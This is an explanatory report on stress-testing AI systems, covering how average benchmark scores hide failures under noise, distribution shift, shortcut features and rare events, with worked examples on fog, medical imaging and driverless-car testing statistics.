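# Stress testing AI systems on noisy and unprecedented inputs, and what average benchmark scores leave out

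## What is a stress test, and how does it differ from an average benchmark score?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with known correct answers, used to score and compare AI systems. The inputs may be photographs to label, exam questions to answer or past weather to forecast. The published figure is usually the system's average-case score, which is the share of inputs it handles correctly, with each input counting equally. A stress test evaluates a system on inputs designed or selected to check a stated expectation that the average-case score does not check, such as that the system still recognises road signs in fog or gives the same answer when a question contains a spelling mistake. A system can earn a very high average-case score and still fail a stress test badly, partly because failures on a small share of inputs barely lower an average.

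Benchmarks in their present form date from the late 1980s. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes how DARPA, the US defence research agency, began to score systems on concrete problems with data that the builders had not seen, after years of large promises and disappointing results.

### How a benchmark score is made

Take a model f that labels images. Evaluators need n test images, each image xᵢ with its correct label yᵢ, and a loss ℓ, which is a rule that assigns a penalty to every answer. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The benchmark result is the mean penalty, or empirical error:

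R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

With the 0-or-1 loss, accuracy is one minus the error. Twenty wrong labels in 1,000 images give an error of 0.02 and an accuracy of 98%.

Hardly anyone cares about those particular 1,000 images, though. The quantity of interest is the expected error (or expected loss), the average penalty over an endless supply of further images from the same source:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

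"The same source" means the same input distribution, with the same kinds of input in the same proportions. The test result estimates the expected error much as a poll estimates an election result, and Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for the estimate to be sound. The test data must be independent of the model, so nobody may train it on them. Evaluators must have drawn the inputs independently from one unchanging distribution (the "i.i.d." assumption, for "independent and identically distributed"). There must also be enough test data.

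The number of test questions needed depends on the precision wanted. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. If each of n questions is scored right or wrong and the mean score is s, the standard error is √(s(1−s)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. For a score of 98% on 1,000 images, the interval extends about 0.9 percentage points each way. The formula assumes a large sample, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

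When the conditions hold, the result can be used to predict average performance on new inputs and to compare models on the same problem. But the guarantee covers only the average over one distribution, not any particular kind of input within it, and it no longer applies if the distribution changes.

It is often unclear which distribution a benchmark samples. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Of these, 17.1% used random sampling to choose test items, and only 7.0% relied on it alone. A further 12.3% took all their items from readily available datasets. One of the paper's examples is AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict performance on larger numbers.

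The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has named part of this gap. Its *New Report* summarises *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a guide by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) that separates "benchmark accuracy", the score on the fixed questions, from "generalized accuracy", the score across the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Even generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark, so it may not cover a foggy photograph.

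### The same model in more fog

Suppose a classifier labels 98% of clear images correctly and 30% of foggy ones. If 1% of its images are foggy, its average accuracy is 0.99 × 98 + 0.01 × 30, or 97.3%. On a coast where 20% of images are foggy, the same model's average falls to 0.80 × 98 + 0.20 × 30, or 84.4%, because foggy images have more weight in the average.

This affects how classifiers rank. A second, hypothetical classifier might be slightly less accurate than the first on clear images (97%) but far more accurate on foggy ones (90%).

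| Share of foggy images | 98% clear, 30% foggy | 97% clear, 90% foggy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| 1% | 97.3% | 96.9% |
| 20% | 84.4% | 95.6% |

On a benchmark with 1% fog the fragile model wins. The order flips once fog passes about 1.6% of images.

Error bars would not have predicted the lower coastal score. A test set of 1,000 images with 1% fog contains about ten foggy ones, and the 95% interval around 97.3% runs from roughly 96.3% to 98.3%. The coastal figure of 84.4% lies far outside that interval, even though the interval is statistically correct, because it accounts only for random sampling from one distribution and the coastal images come from another. If the training photographs contained little or no fog, each foggy photograph is also an out-of-distribution input, meaning an input of a kind that was absent from, or very rare in, the training data.

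The average-case score is still the right figure for a buyer when the mix of inputs is stable and all errors do about the same harm, but those conditions are hard to meet. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (2026), a position paper on forecasting models, argues that people who deploy a model also need to know under what conditions it fails, how it fails, whether the failure spreads and what follows from it. A mean error gives none of this information. The paper also calls benchmark reform inescapable, a stronger claim than the fog arithmetic supports. The arithmetic supports publishing the 98% and the 30% separately, because anyone who has both can work out the average for their own weather.

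### Contracts, and three ways to test them

This report uses the definition of a stress test in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), which starts from a "contract", an explicit statement of how a model should behave. An ordinary benchmark checks one contract, which concerns the model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. Stress tests check whether a model meets other contracts by "observing its outputs on specifically designed inputs". A contract is useful only if some result could show that the model breaks it.

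The idea comes from *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020), which insists that a contract be explicit and hold only in a stated context. Knowing where a model's errors fall is useful apart from knowing how many it makes. In the paper's example, a classifier is right half the time on a two-way choice, which is no better than a coin flip, but a user who can see a pattern in its mistakes can still rely on it for the cases it tends to get right.

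*Trust in AI* (2022) breaks a contract into an input distribution, a set of tasks and a rule for what counts as success. A contract for the fog case might require the system to label road signs in photographs taken with visibility below 100 metres and to get at least 95% of the labels right. The same model can satisfy one contract and fail another.

D'Amour and colleagues sort stress tests into stratified, shifted and contrastive.

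In a stratified test, evaluators split an ordinary test set into subgroups and score each one. In one example, researchers scored a classifier of skin conditions separately for each skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, a standard grading of skin by its response to sunlight. Type V accounted for only 109 images, under 3% of the test set, so a model could mislabel all of them and lose less than three percentage points of overall accuracy. The researchers also judged 109 images too few to characterise performance on type V reliably, a shortage that stratifying can reveal but can't correct.

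In a shifted test, evaluators change the input distribution in a specific way and measure average performance again. They may alter the existing images or collect new ones under different conditions, as when the same team tested a model for diabetic eye disease on photographs from a type of camera missing from its training data. Performance can drop sharply. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, averaged 75.9% on the unaltered images of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, but 60.7% with the strongest brightness change and 10.0% with the strongest motion blur. These 2020 results for an older network don't indicate how current systems would score, but they show that the fog example is not exaggerated.

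In a contrastive test, evaluators make matched versions of a single input and check whether the output changes when it should not, or stays the same when it should change. D'Amour and colleagues took a language model that scores how similar two sentences are and had it compare "a doctor is walking" with both "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking". If the model has learned no link between gender and the profession, the two scores should be the same on average. Such tests are easy to build because nobody has to decide what the correct similarity is.

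Measuring consistency can mislead, because a model can be consistently wrong. A classifier that answers "dog" to every picture is perfectly consistent. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports a related problem. A medical model that its developers have compressed too aggressively may seldom change its answer under perturbation (a controlled change to an input), because it no longer extracts enough from the text for the change to make a difference. The study had only 240 test cases and used another language model as the judge, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Publishing baseline accuracy (the accuracy on the unaltered inputs) beside any measure of stability is an easy precaution.

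Stress test results can also be averaged. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) found that medical models with similar leaderboard scores responded very differently to five stress tests, which included missing images and changed answer formats. It then averaged the five results into one robustness score per model. This score is useful for ranking models, but it can hide a very poor result on one test when the other four are good, just as the 97.3% score hid the poor results in fog.

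### Four kinds of difficult input

People use "robustness" for performance on very different inputs, and the differences matter to what a test can establish.

Noisy inputs are familiar content in degraded form, such as a blurred road sign or a question full of typing errors. Evaluators can make as many as they want from clean inputs whose correct answers they already have.

Rare inputs appear in the records, but there are too few of them, as with the 109 skin images. A larger or better-targeted collection can in principle solve this problem.

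Unprecedented inputs are out-of-distribution inputs with no recorded example, such as a storm stronger than any yet measured. Evaluators can't sample them from recorded data, and have no observed frequency for weighting them in an average. They have to construct or simulate such inputs, then argue that these resemble what might really happen.

Adversarial inputs are ones that an opponent has chosen to make the system fail. They mark the worst-case limit. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set out the contrast in three expressions, where c is a corruption such as blur, δ is a tailored alteration and b is a small cap on its size:

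- ordinary accuracy: P(f(x) = y)
- corruption robustness: the average over c of P(f(c(x)) = y)
- adversarial robustness: the minimum over δ smaller than b of P(f(x + δ) = y)

The middle line is still an average, but over corrupted images in a mix chosen by the test's designers. The last line replaces the average with a minimum, the lowest accuracy that alterations of that size can cause. Thick fog changes an image far more than a typical b allows, so accuracy in fog can be lower than even this minimum.

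A good result on one kind of input is weak evidence about the others. A Stanford project, described by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tested more than 500 vision models on five measures of reliability, including accuracy on slightly changed data, detection of very unfamiliar data and resistance to tampering. Almost every change to the training improved one measure and left the others about the same, although starting from a model already trained on other data helped on all five. The desired behaviour can also depend on the kind of input. A tumour classifier should still work on images from another hospital's scanner, but if an image shows a type of tumour missing from its training data, it should ideally flag the image and leave the diagnosis to a person.

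### Severity and the degradation curve

The severity of a perturbation is its strength on a stated scale, such as how thick the fog in an image is. A degradation curve plots accuracy against severity, starting from baseline accuracy at severity zero. Hendrycks and Dietterich's test set, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions, including fog, at five levels of severity each.

Severity is easy to confuse with frequency. The coastal example varied how *often* fog occurred and held its effect fixed, while a degradation curve varies how *thick* it is. Accuracy in the field depends on both:

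field accuracy = Σ w(s) × a(s)

Here a(s) is accuracy at severity s, which a stress test can measure, and w(s) is the share of inputs at that severity, which has to come from the setting where the system is used.

Adding up a classifier's errors hides the shape of the curve. Hendrycks and Dietterich sum the errors over the five levels and divide by those of AlexNet, an early network used as a baseline. A classifier with accuracies of 90, 90, 90, 20 and 10% across the levels gets the same summary score as one with 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40%, because both average 60%. The first is the better choice if conditions never pass level 3, but a very poor one if they do. Someone must also state a threshold to determine where on the curve a system has "broken".

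The same severity level is not equally hard for every corruption. *SwordBench* (2026), which tested the image model CLIP, found that one form of random noise visibly hurt accuracy from level 3 and a closely related form only from level 4. It left out level 5 because the corruption often hid the object, and at that strength a wrong answer may reflect missing information more than a weakness in the model. Numbered levels also mean little to the people who run a road or a power grid. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* criticizes tests that state severity as the variance of added noise for this reason, and proposes scenarios such as a surge in electricity demand during a heat wave, or a sensor that drifts for a sustained period. For fog, the natural unit would be metres of visibility, which a road operator can compare with local weather records.

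## Does a better benchmark score predict better behaviour on unfamiliar inputs?

Across hundreds of real image classifiers, the model with the higher benchmark score usually does better on unfamiliar images too. Clear reversals are rare, unlike in the example of the two hypothetical fog classifiers, where the one that scored better on clear images did far worse in fog. But when two models have nearly the same score, the benchmark predicts poorly which will do better on unfamiliar images, and for some groups of inputs the higher-scoring model can do worse.

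### Accuracy on the line

The main evidence in the benchmark's favour comes from *Accuracy on the Line*, in which Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds. They measured each model's accuracy on test data from the same distribution as its training data (ordinary accuracy) and on test data from a different distribution (shifted accuracy). On a chart of shifted accuracy against ordinary accuracy, each model is a point.

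Theory gave little reason to expect a pattern. The classical results only cap the gap between the two accuracies, using some measure d of the distance between the two distributions D and D′:

|ordinary accuracy − shifted accuracy| ≤ d(D, D′)

In theory, if two distributions are far apart, a model's accuracy on one is compatible with almost any accuracy on the other. Yet when models were plotted by their accuracy on both, the points fell close to a straight line. One group of 1,060 models was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and tested on new pictures collected by closely repeating the original procedure. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on the new pictures. The figure was 99.0% for simulated fog and 98.4% for satellite photographs taken in later years. Older methods such as nearest-neighbour matching lay on the same line as neural networks.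 More data from the same source, longer training or different settings moved a model along the line but not off it.

The line is straight only after a change of scale, because accuracy can't pass 100%. Miller and colleagues use the probit function, Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. The relation is then

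Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b

If a = 1 and b = −1, for example, a model with 84.1% ordinary accuracy falls to 50% under the shift, while one with 97.7% falls to 84.1%. The second model scores about 14 points higher on the benchmark and 34 points higher on the unfamiliar images.

Anyone who has tested many models under one shift can use the line to predict how another model will do under that shift. For a shift that nobody has measured, a and b are unknown, so a benchmark score alone isn't enough to predict how far accuracy will drop.

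Under some shifts, accuracy on ordinary inputs has no linear relationship with accuracy on the shifted ones. The paper's clearest example is detecting tumours in tissue slides. Models with 95% accuracy on ordinary slides scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on slides from an unseen hospital. The relationship was also loose for CIFAR-10 pictures with plain random noise, where a line accounted for 44% of the variation. That figure rose to 93% for noise with the same statistical structure as the pictures.

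A simple mathematical model explains part of this. Suppose that the inputs form two bell-shaped clouds, one for each label, and that the shift moves the clouds, changes their spread, or both. Classifiers that draw a straight boundary between the clouds then fall almost perfectly on a line, provided that part of the movement is in a random direction unrelated to the classifier. An adversary breaks this condition by choosing the direction after studying the classifier, so the line disappears. The mathematical model also predicts the poor fit for plain noise. However, it is far simpler than real photographs and can't predict which real shifts will produce a line.

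### Gains beyond the line

If better models do better on unfamiliar images anyway, then a training method that raises shifted accuracy may simply have produced a better model all round. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a way to separate the two effects. They ran 204 ImageNet models through 213 test conditions. From the 78 models with no special robustness training they fitted a baseline, β, which gives the shifted accuracy to expect at each level of ordinary accuracy. A model's effective robustness, ρ, is its distance above or below that baseline:

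ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(ordinary accuracy of f)

In the paper's example, one model's accuracy drops from 80% to 75% on shifted images, and another's drops from 90% to 76%. If the baseline predicts 68% for the first and 80% for the second, their effective robustness, the difference between actual and predicted accuracy, is +7 and −4 points. The second model is still slightly more accurate on the shifted images, so it is the better choice for someone who only wants the most correct labels there. Effective robustness is more useful for judging training methods than for choosing a product.

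On natural shifts, which consist of unmodified photographs, most techniques for improving robustness gave no effective robustness. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but the gains were small and uneven. One model trained on 300 million images scored 1.1 points above the baseline, while another trained on the same images scored 0.23 points below it.

A model can also have a positive ρ even though its training made it less accurate on unfamiliar inputs. Taori and colleagues tested models on video, scoring each one on the worst frame from a short run of nearly identical frames. Models trained against adversarial inputs averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on one such test. But for ResNet-50 networks, this training lowered accuracy on that test by an average of 8.5 points compared with the same network without it. The training reduced ordinary accuracy so much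 that the models were above the line even though they got more frames wrong.

### Equal scores from different models

The models on these charts vary widely, but a team that has already settled on one network and one dataset is choosing between training runs that scored about the same. The problem then is underspecification, which means that one training procedure can produce many models with equal test scores but different behaviour on other inputs.

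D'Amour and colleagues use an epidemic to show how models that fit the same data equally well can make different predictions. In a standard model of infection, early cases grow at the rate k − 1/D, where k is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only that difference. If cases grow at 0.1 a day, then k = 0.3 with D = 5 fits the data as well as k = 0.15 with D = 20. But at the peak, about 6% of the population is infected at once under the first pair of values and about 30% under the second. When the researchers fitted such a model by computer, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

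A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers instead of two. To see how much training leaves undetermined, the team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets chance elements of training such as the network's starting weights. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images. All 30 started from the same pretrained network, so they differed only in their fine-tuning.

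The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. The four corruptions come from ImageNet-C, at its highest severity. ObjectNet contains new photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
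| Low contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies had nearly the same scores on unaltered images, but the spread was 24 times as large on heavily pixelated ones. The average score on those pixelated images was only 19.7%, and if the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically be about 11 points apart. ImageNet scores did not help identify which copies would do better on corrupted images. For every corruption, the 95% interval for the correlation between ImageNet score and corrupted-image score included zero. ObjectNet was a partial exception, since BiT copies with better ImageNet scores tended to do better there (a rank correlation of 0.47).

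Even with equal accuracy, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels, on average, to 16% of the ordinary ImageNet photographs and 51% of the ObjectNet ones.

The same thing happened with the team's model for diabetic eye disease. The researchers made ten copies, again varying only the random starting point of the last training stage, and scored each by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a diseased eye above a healthy one. The scores varied more on 287 photographs from an unseen type of camera than on the 3,712 photographs of the standard test, and the smaller sample did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities of disease for the four camera types seen in training, but their reliability clearly differed for the fifth. Ten copies and 287 photographs are modest evidence, but a clinic with the new camera could not have used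 the standard test results to distinguish these two copies.

### Shortcut features

Copies of one network can behave differently because there is often more than one way to get the training examples right. One way is to rely on a shortcut feature, which accompanies the correct answer in the training data but isn't what makes it correct. Doctors often draw on the skin around a lesion they suspect is cancerous, and D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on these ink marks. Relying on the marks raises the score on a benchmark that includes them, but the marks are absent in a clinic that uses the classifier before any doctor has looked at the patient.

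The ink conveys a doctor's judgement, so a model that ignores it can't get the top benchmark score. Every well-trained copy should therefore acquire the same fault. In many other tasks, the true feature would be enough by itself, but nothing in the training data makes it a better choice than the shortcut, so which one a copy uses may depend on the seed. For example, the same team ran the sentence-similarity test with the walking doctor on 100 versions of BERT, an early language model. All agreed with human ratings of similarity about equally well (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90), but they linked gender to professions to very different degrees. The correlation between their gender associations and actual US employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

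*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows how imbalances in the data can pull a simple classifier towards a shortcut, such as the background of a picture, even on easy tasks where one would expect training to find the right feature.

When models rely on shortcuts, those with better benchmark scores can even tend to do worse on unfamiliar inputs. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to cause this negative correlation.

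### Reversed rankings inside a test set

Because shortcuts should produce such reversals, many researchers took the usual upward line as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology dispute this in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They argue that a test set can have an upward line overall but a downward line within a large part of it.

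In an invented example, two models each read 100 X-rays from a new hospital. Model A, which scored higher on the original benchmark, gets 52 of the first 70 right and 28 of the other 30, a total of 80. Model B gets 56 and 20, a total of 76. A has the higher total, although B is more accurate on the group that makes up 70% of the X-rays.

To look for such cases, the researchers trained large pools of models, including 1,800 for chest X-rays. They trained the X-ray models on four public collections to detect whether an image shows any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth source and recorded which images each model got right. Using a search procedure called OODSelect, they looked for a subset of a chosen size on which the models' accuracy had the lowest possible correlation with their ordinary accuracy. They held out one fifth of the models from the search and its tuning,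 and used only those to measure the final correlation.

The correlation was 0.85 over all the X-rays, but −0.83 on a selected subset of 50,000 images (70% of the total). It stayed at 0.85 on random subsets of the same size. The table shows, for each of five test sets in the paper, the largest subset reported to have a clearly negative correlation (−0.3 or lower). The last column uses rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models and so gives less weight to outliers.

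| Shifted test set | Size of subset | Correlation, all | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife photographs | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |

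The paper's figures for the 55,000 X-rays are inconsistent, since it also gives their correlation as −0.60 and their share as 75%. The result for hospital 5 is less certain than the paper suggests, because the rank correlation there is positive. In PACS, a set of drawings and photographs, the largest such subset held only 6% of the test images. The results support the milder wording in the conference version by Salaudeen and colleagues, which says that the upward line "can be" an artifact of pooling different examples. Another version of the abstract says that it "is often" one.

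Selecting test images based on models' answers can itself create odd patterns. ImageNet-A, one of the test sets that Taori and colleagues used, consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 had mislabelled. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, and accuracy climbed steeply for stronger ones, so the selection had put a sharp bend in the line. The MIT group's reversals also appear in models that its search never used, which is its best defence against this objection. On the X-rays, they appeared even in models from entirely different families of network, though more weakly.

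It is harder to say what the selected images have in common. A category called "Pleural Other", for conditions of the lining of the lungs, accounted for 68% of the selected X-rays, only slightly more than the 61% in the full set. AI models asked to describe the selected images gave no consistent answer. Salaudeen and colleagues also argue that the subsets aren't just hard or mislabelled images, because the correlation is near zero for the images that models most often get wrong. Their detailed results fit this argument less well, with a correlation of −0.40 for the 5,000 hardest X-rays. A hospital could learn from this work that a reversal exists and still not know which of its patients are affected.

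MIT EECS's news article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at the second. The paper's evidence is weaker than that, because it reports correlations across hundreds of models, on images rather than patients, and doesn't track how the top model ranks on the new data. A correlation of −0.46 allows many exceptions. It also doesn't measure the size of the differences, since a ranking can reverse among models whose accuracies are a point apart.

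### Do the findings conflict?

In the seed experiment, the network with the better benchmark score also did better on pixelated images. The BiT copies average 10.3 points more than the ResNet-50 copies on ImageNet and 35.8 points more on pixelated images. The gap under pixelation is 15 times the spread between ResNet-50 copies.

These figures amount to roughly 3.5 points on pixelated images for each point on ImageNet. The ResNet-50 copies typically differ by about 0.1 point on ImageNet, which at that rate would change pixelated accuracy by about a third of a point. The actual spread is 2.4 points. Even if the line held perfectly on average, the correlation within the 50 copies would be only about 0.15, and it would take some 170 copies to distinguish that from zero. The missing correlation is therefore not evidence against the line. Still, ImageNet differences of a tenth of a point are useless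 for choosing among copies that may differ by ten points on stress tests.

A larger experiment by D'Amour and colleagues fits this reading. They built 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure that all did about equally well on British test data, then tested them on people of other backgrounds. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.135, which is detectable with so many predictors but of little practical use.

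The line also depends on which models are compared. Miller and colleagues found no precise trend on the tissue slides, but the MIT group, with its own pool of 944 models, found correlations of 0.80 and 0.99 on slides from two hospitals in the same collection. A pool ranging from very weak to very strong models tends to show a clearer line than a pool of similar models.

The MIT results conflict with one interpretation of the line, that its upward slope means harmful shortcuts are rare. Some researchers reply that a correlation isn't spurious if it holds on new data as a whole. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that researchers commonly call a correlation spurious when it fails outside the training data, so whether it counts as spurious depends on which outside data they test. A hospital that must buy one model for all its patients may reasonably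 go by the overall ranking, but that choice can be a poor one for patients in a group where the ranking is reversed.

### Large pretrained models

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers trained on one well-defined dataset. Large pretrained models were trained on so much data that it is often unclear what counts as unfamiliar. In the 2021 experiments, models pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the usual line for satellite photographs but followed a different line for wildlife photographs. The MIT group also tested models that handle both images and text, without training them on any of its datasets. The reversals disappeared, and the correlations on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence of robustness, because both test sets may be unfamiliar to such a model, or both may have been in its training data.

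For language models, recent work still finds that ordinary performance reveals a good deal about performance on unfamiliar inputs. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) compared ways of predicting a model's loss on computer code outside its training distribution, and found that loss on familiar text was a better predictor than measurements of the model's internal geometry. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats the link as well established. It first subtracts the part of the results that ordinary performance explains, much as effective robustness does for images, and then asks whether a model that does well on one unfamiliar test also does well on another.

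A user still can't tell from this how far a particular score will fall. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) gives accuracies for several language tasks before and after a change to the input. On one task, accuracy fell from 98% to 83% when the language changed and to 71% when the researchers reworded the question template. On another task, which started at 97%, rewording lowered accuracy by only five points.

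The seed experiment is much harder to repeat at this scale, because each copy would need its own full training run. Even for BERT, the 100 versions came from only five full runs, with the model from each run fine-tuned 20 times. Buyers of a large commercial model usually see one copy and its benchmark scores, so they can't tell how differently a second copy with the same scores might have behaved.

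## How many tests does it take to find or rule out a rare failure?

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. For a limit of one failure in a million uses, they need about three million. Random testing soon becomes too slow or too expensive, so engineers have developed methods that need fewer trials. Most of these methods depend on knowing how probable different inputs are, and an error in those probabilities carries over into the result.

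### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, independently of its other uses. The chance that n trials all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is close when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three: after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

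After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 failures a day for a service with a million daily uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 3,000 trials can't establish that. One failure in those trials would raise the upper bound to about 0.16%. The usual standard error for a benchmark score doesn't capture this uncertainty, because it is zero whenever the score is 100%, regardless of the number of trials.

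The same reasoning shows why road tests alone can't establish that driverless cars are safe. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research institute RAND, starts from the death rate on American roads, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show even that they are probably no worse than human drivers. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

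Real cars will have some failures, so testers also need to know how many miles it takes to measure a failure rate. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the rate for human drivers. The table gives the miles needed at 95% confidence, with the human rate per 100 million miles in brackets.

| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
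|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures during the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, showing it would take 215 billion miles instead of 11 billion. Google's driverless cars covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. Larger fleets cover the distance faster, but the table shows that the distance needed also depends heavily on the kind of failure. Crashes are common enough to measure by driving, but deaths are about 170 times rarer.

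### What the rule assumes

The first assumption to fail is usually that future inputs will resemble the test inputs. Suppose that only 30 of the 3,000 images tested without a failure, or 1%, were foggy. By the rule of three, the failure rate in fog could be as high as 10%. On a coast where 20% of images are foggy, the overall failure rate could then be 2%, twenty times the bound from the test.

The system can also change during testing. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that test evidence is valid only while operating conditions stay materially the same. If a developer changes the model, its instructions or the tools it uses, the affected parts need retesting. A fleet that receives new software every month may never complete 275 million miles with a single version.

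The trials must also be independent. If 3,000 driving tests consist of 30 road scenes with 100 slight variations each, and the variations of each scene tend to pass or fail together, the tests provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, and the bound on the failure rate is nearer 10% than 0.1%. Shared failures cause a similar problem when developers use one AI system to check another. If two systems each missed 1% of errors and failed independently, they would both miss only 1 error in 10,000. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so the real figure could be much closer to 1%.

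Records from actual use avoid the problem of unrealistic test inputs, but they often leave out the total number of uses. Without that number, nobody can calculate an incident rate, because forty reported incidents could come from a thousand uses or a billion.

### Importance sampling

Most random trials are uneventful. In importance sampling, testers deliberately run dangerous inputs more often than they occur in real use, then give each failure a smaller weight to compensate. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in real use, q(x) its probability in the test, and I(x) equal 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. After n trials drawn from q, the estimated failure rate is

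p̂ = (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

An input that is 1,000 times as common in the test as in real use gets a weight of 1/1,000. On average, the weights exactly cancel the difference in frequency, because q(x) × P(x)/q(x) = P(x).

Suppose that one drive in 10,000 is in dense fog, that a car crashes on 10% of those drives, and that it never crashes otherwise. Its overall crash rate is 1 in 100,000. Testers simulate 1,000 drives, half of them in dense fog, and see about 50 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, which is also 1 in 100,000. The random error is about 14%. To get the same precision with fog at its natural frequency, testers would need to simulate more than five million drives.

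The reduction in tests depends on an accurate P. If dense fog actually occurs on one drive in 1,000, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate, even though every simulated drive was accurate. A poor choice of q can also distort the estimate. A crash in clear weather would have a weight of about 2, so a single one would raise the estimate about 200-fold. If such crashes can happen but none occurs in the tests, the estimate will look precise but be far too low. Finding a good q gets harder as the number of input variables grows. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) rejected importance sampling for neural networks for this reason.

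Traffic has many variables, since every nearby car can change speed or lane at any moment. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to choose q for these variables. In their simulator, the surrounding cars normally behave like those in recorded traffic. At selected moments, the network makes one of them more likely to make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as a sudden lane change. The program records how much more likely the manoeuvre became so that it can weight any crash.

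Training the network was difficult because almost nothing in ordinary driving leads to a crash, so the researchers removed moments with no immediate danger from the training data. In a simpler task, training a network to cause as many crashes as possible, they dropped 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on all the steps made no progress.

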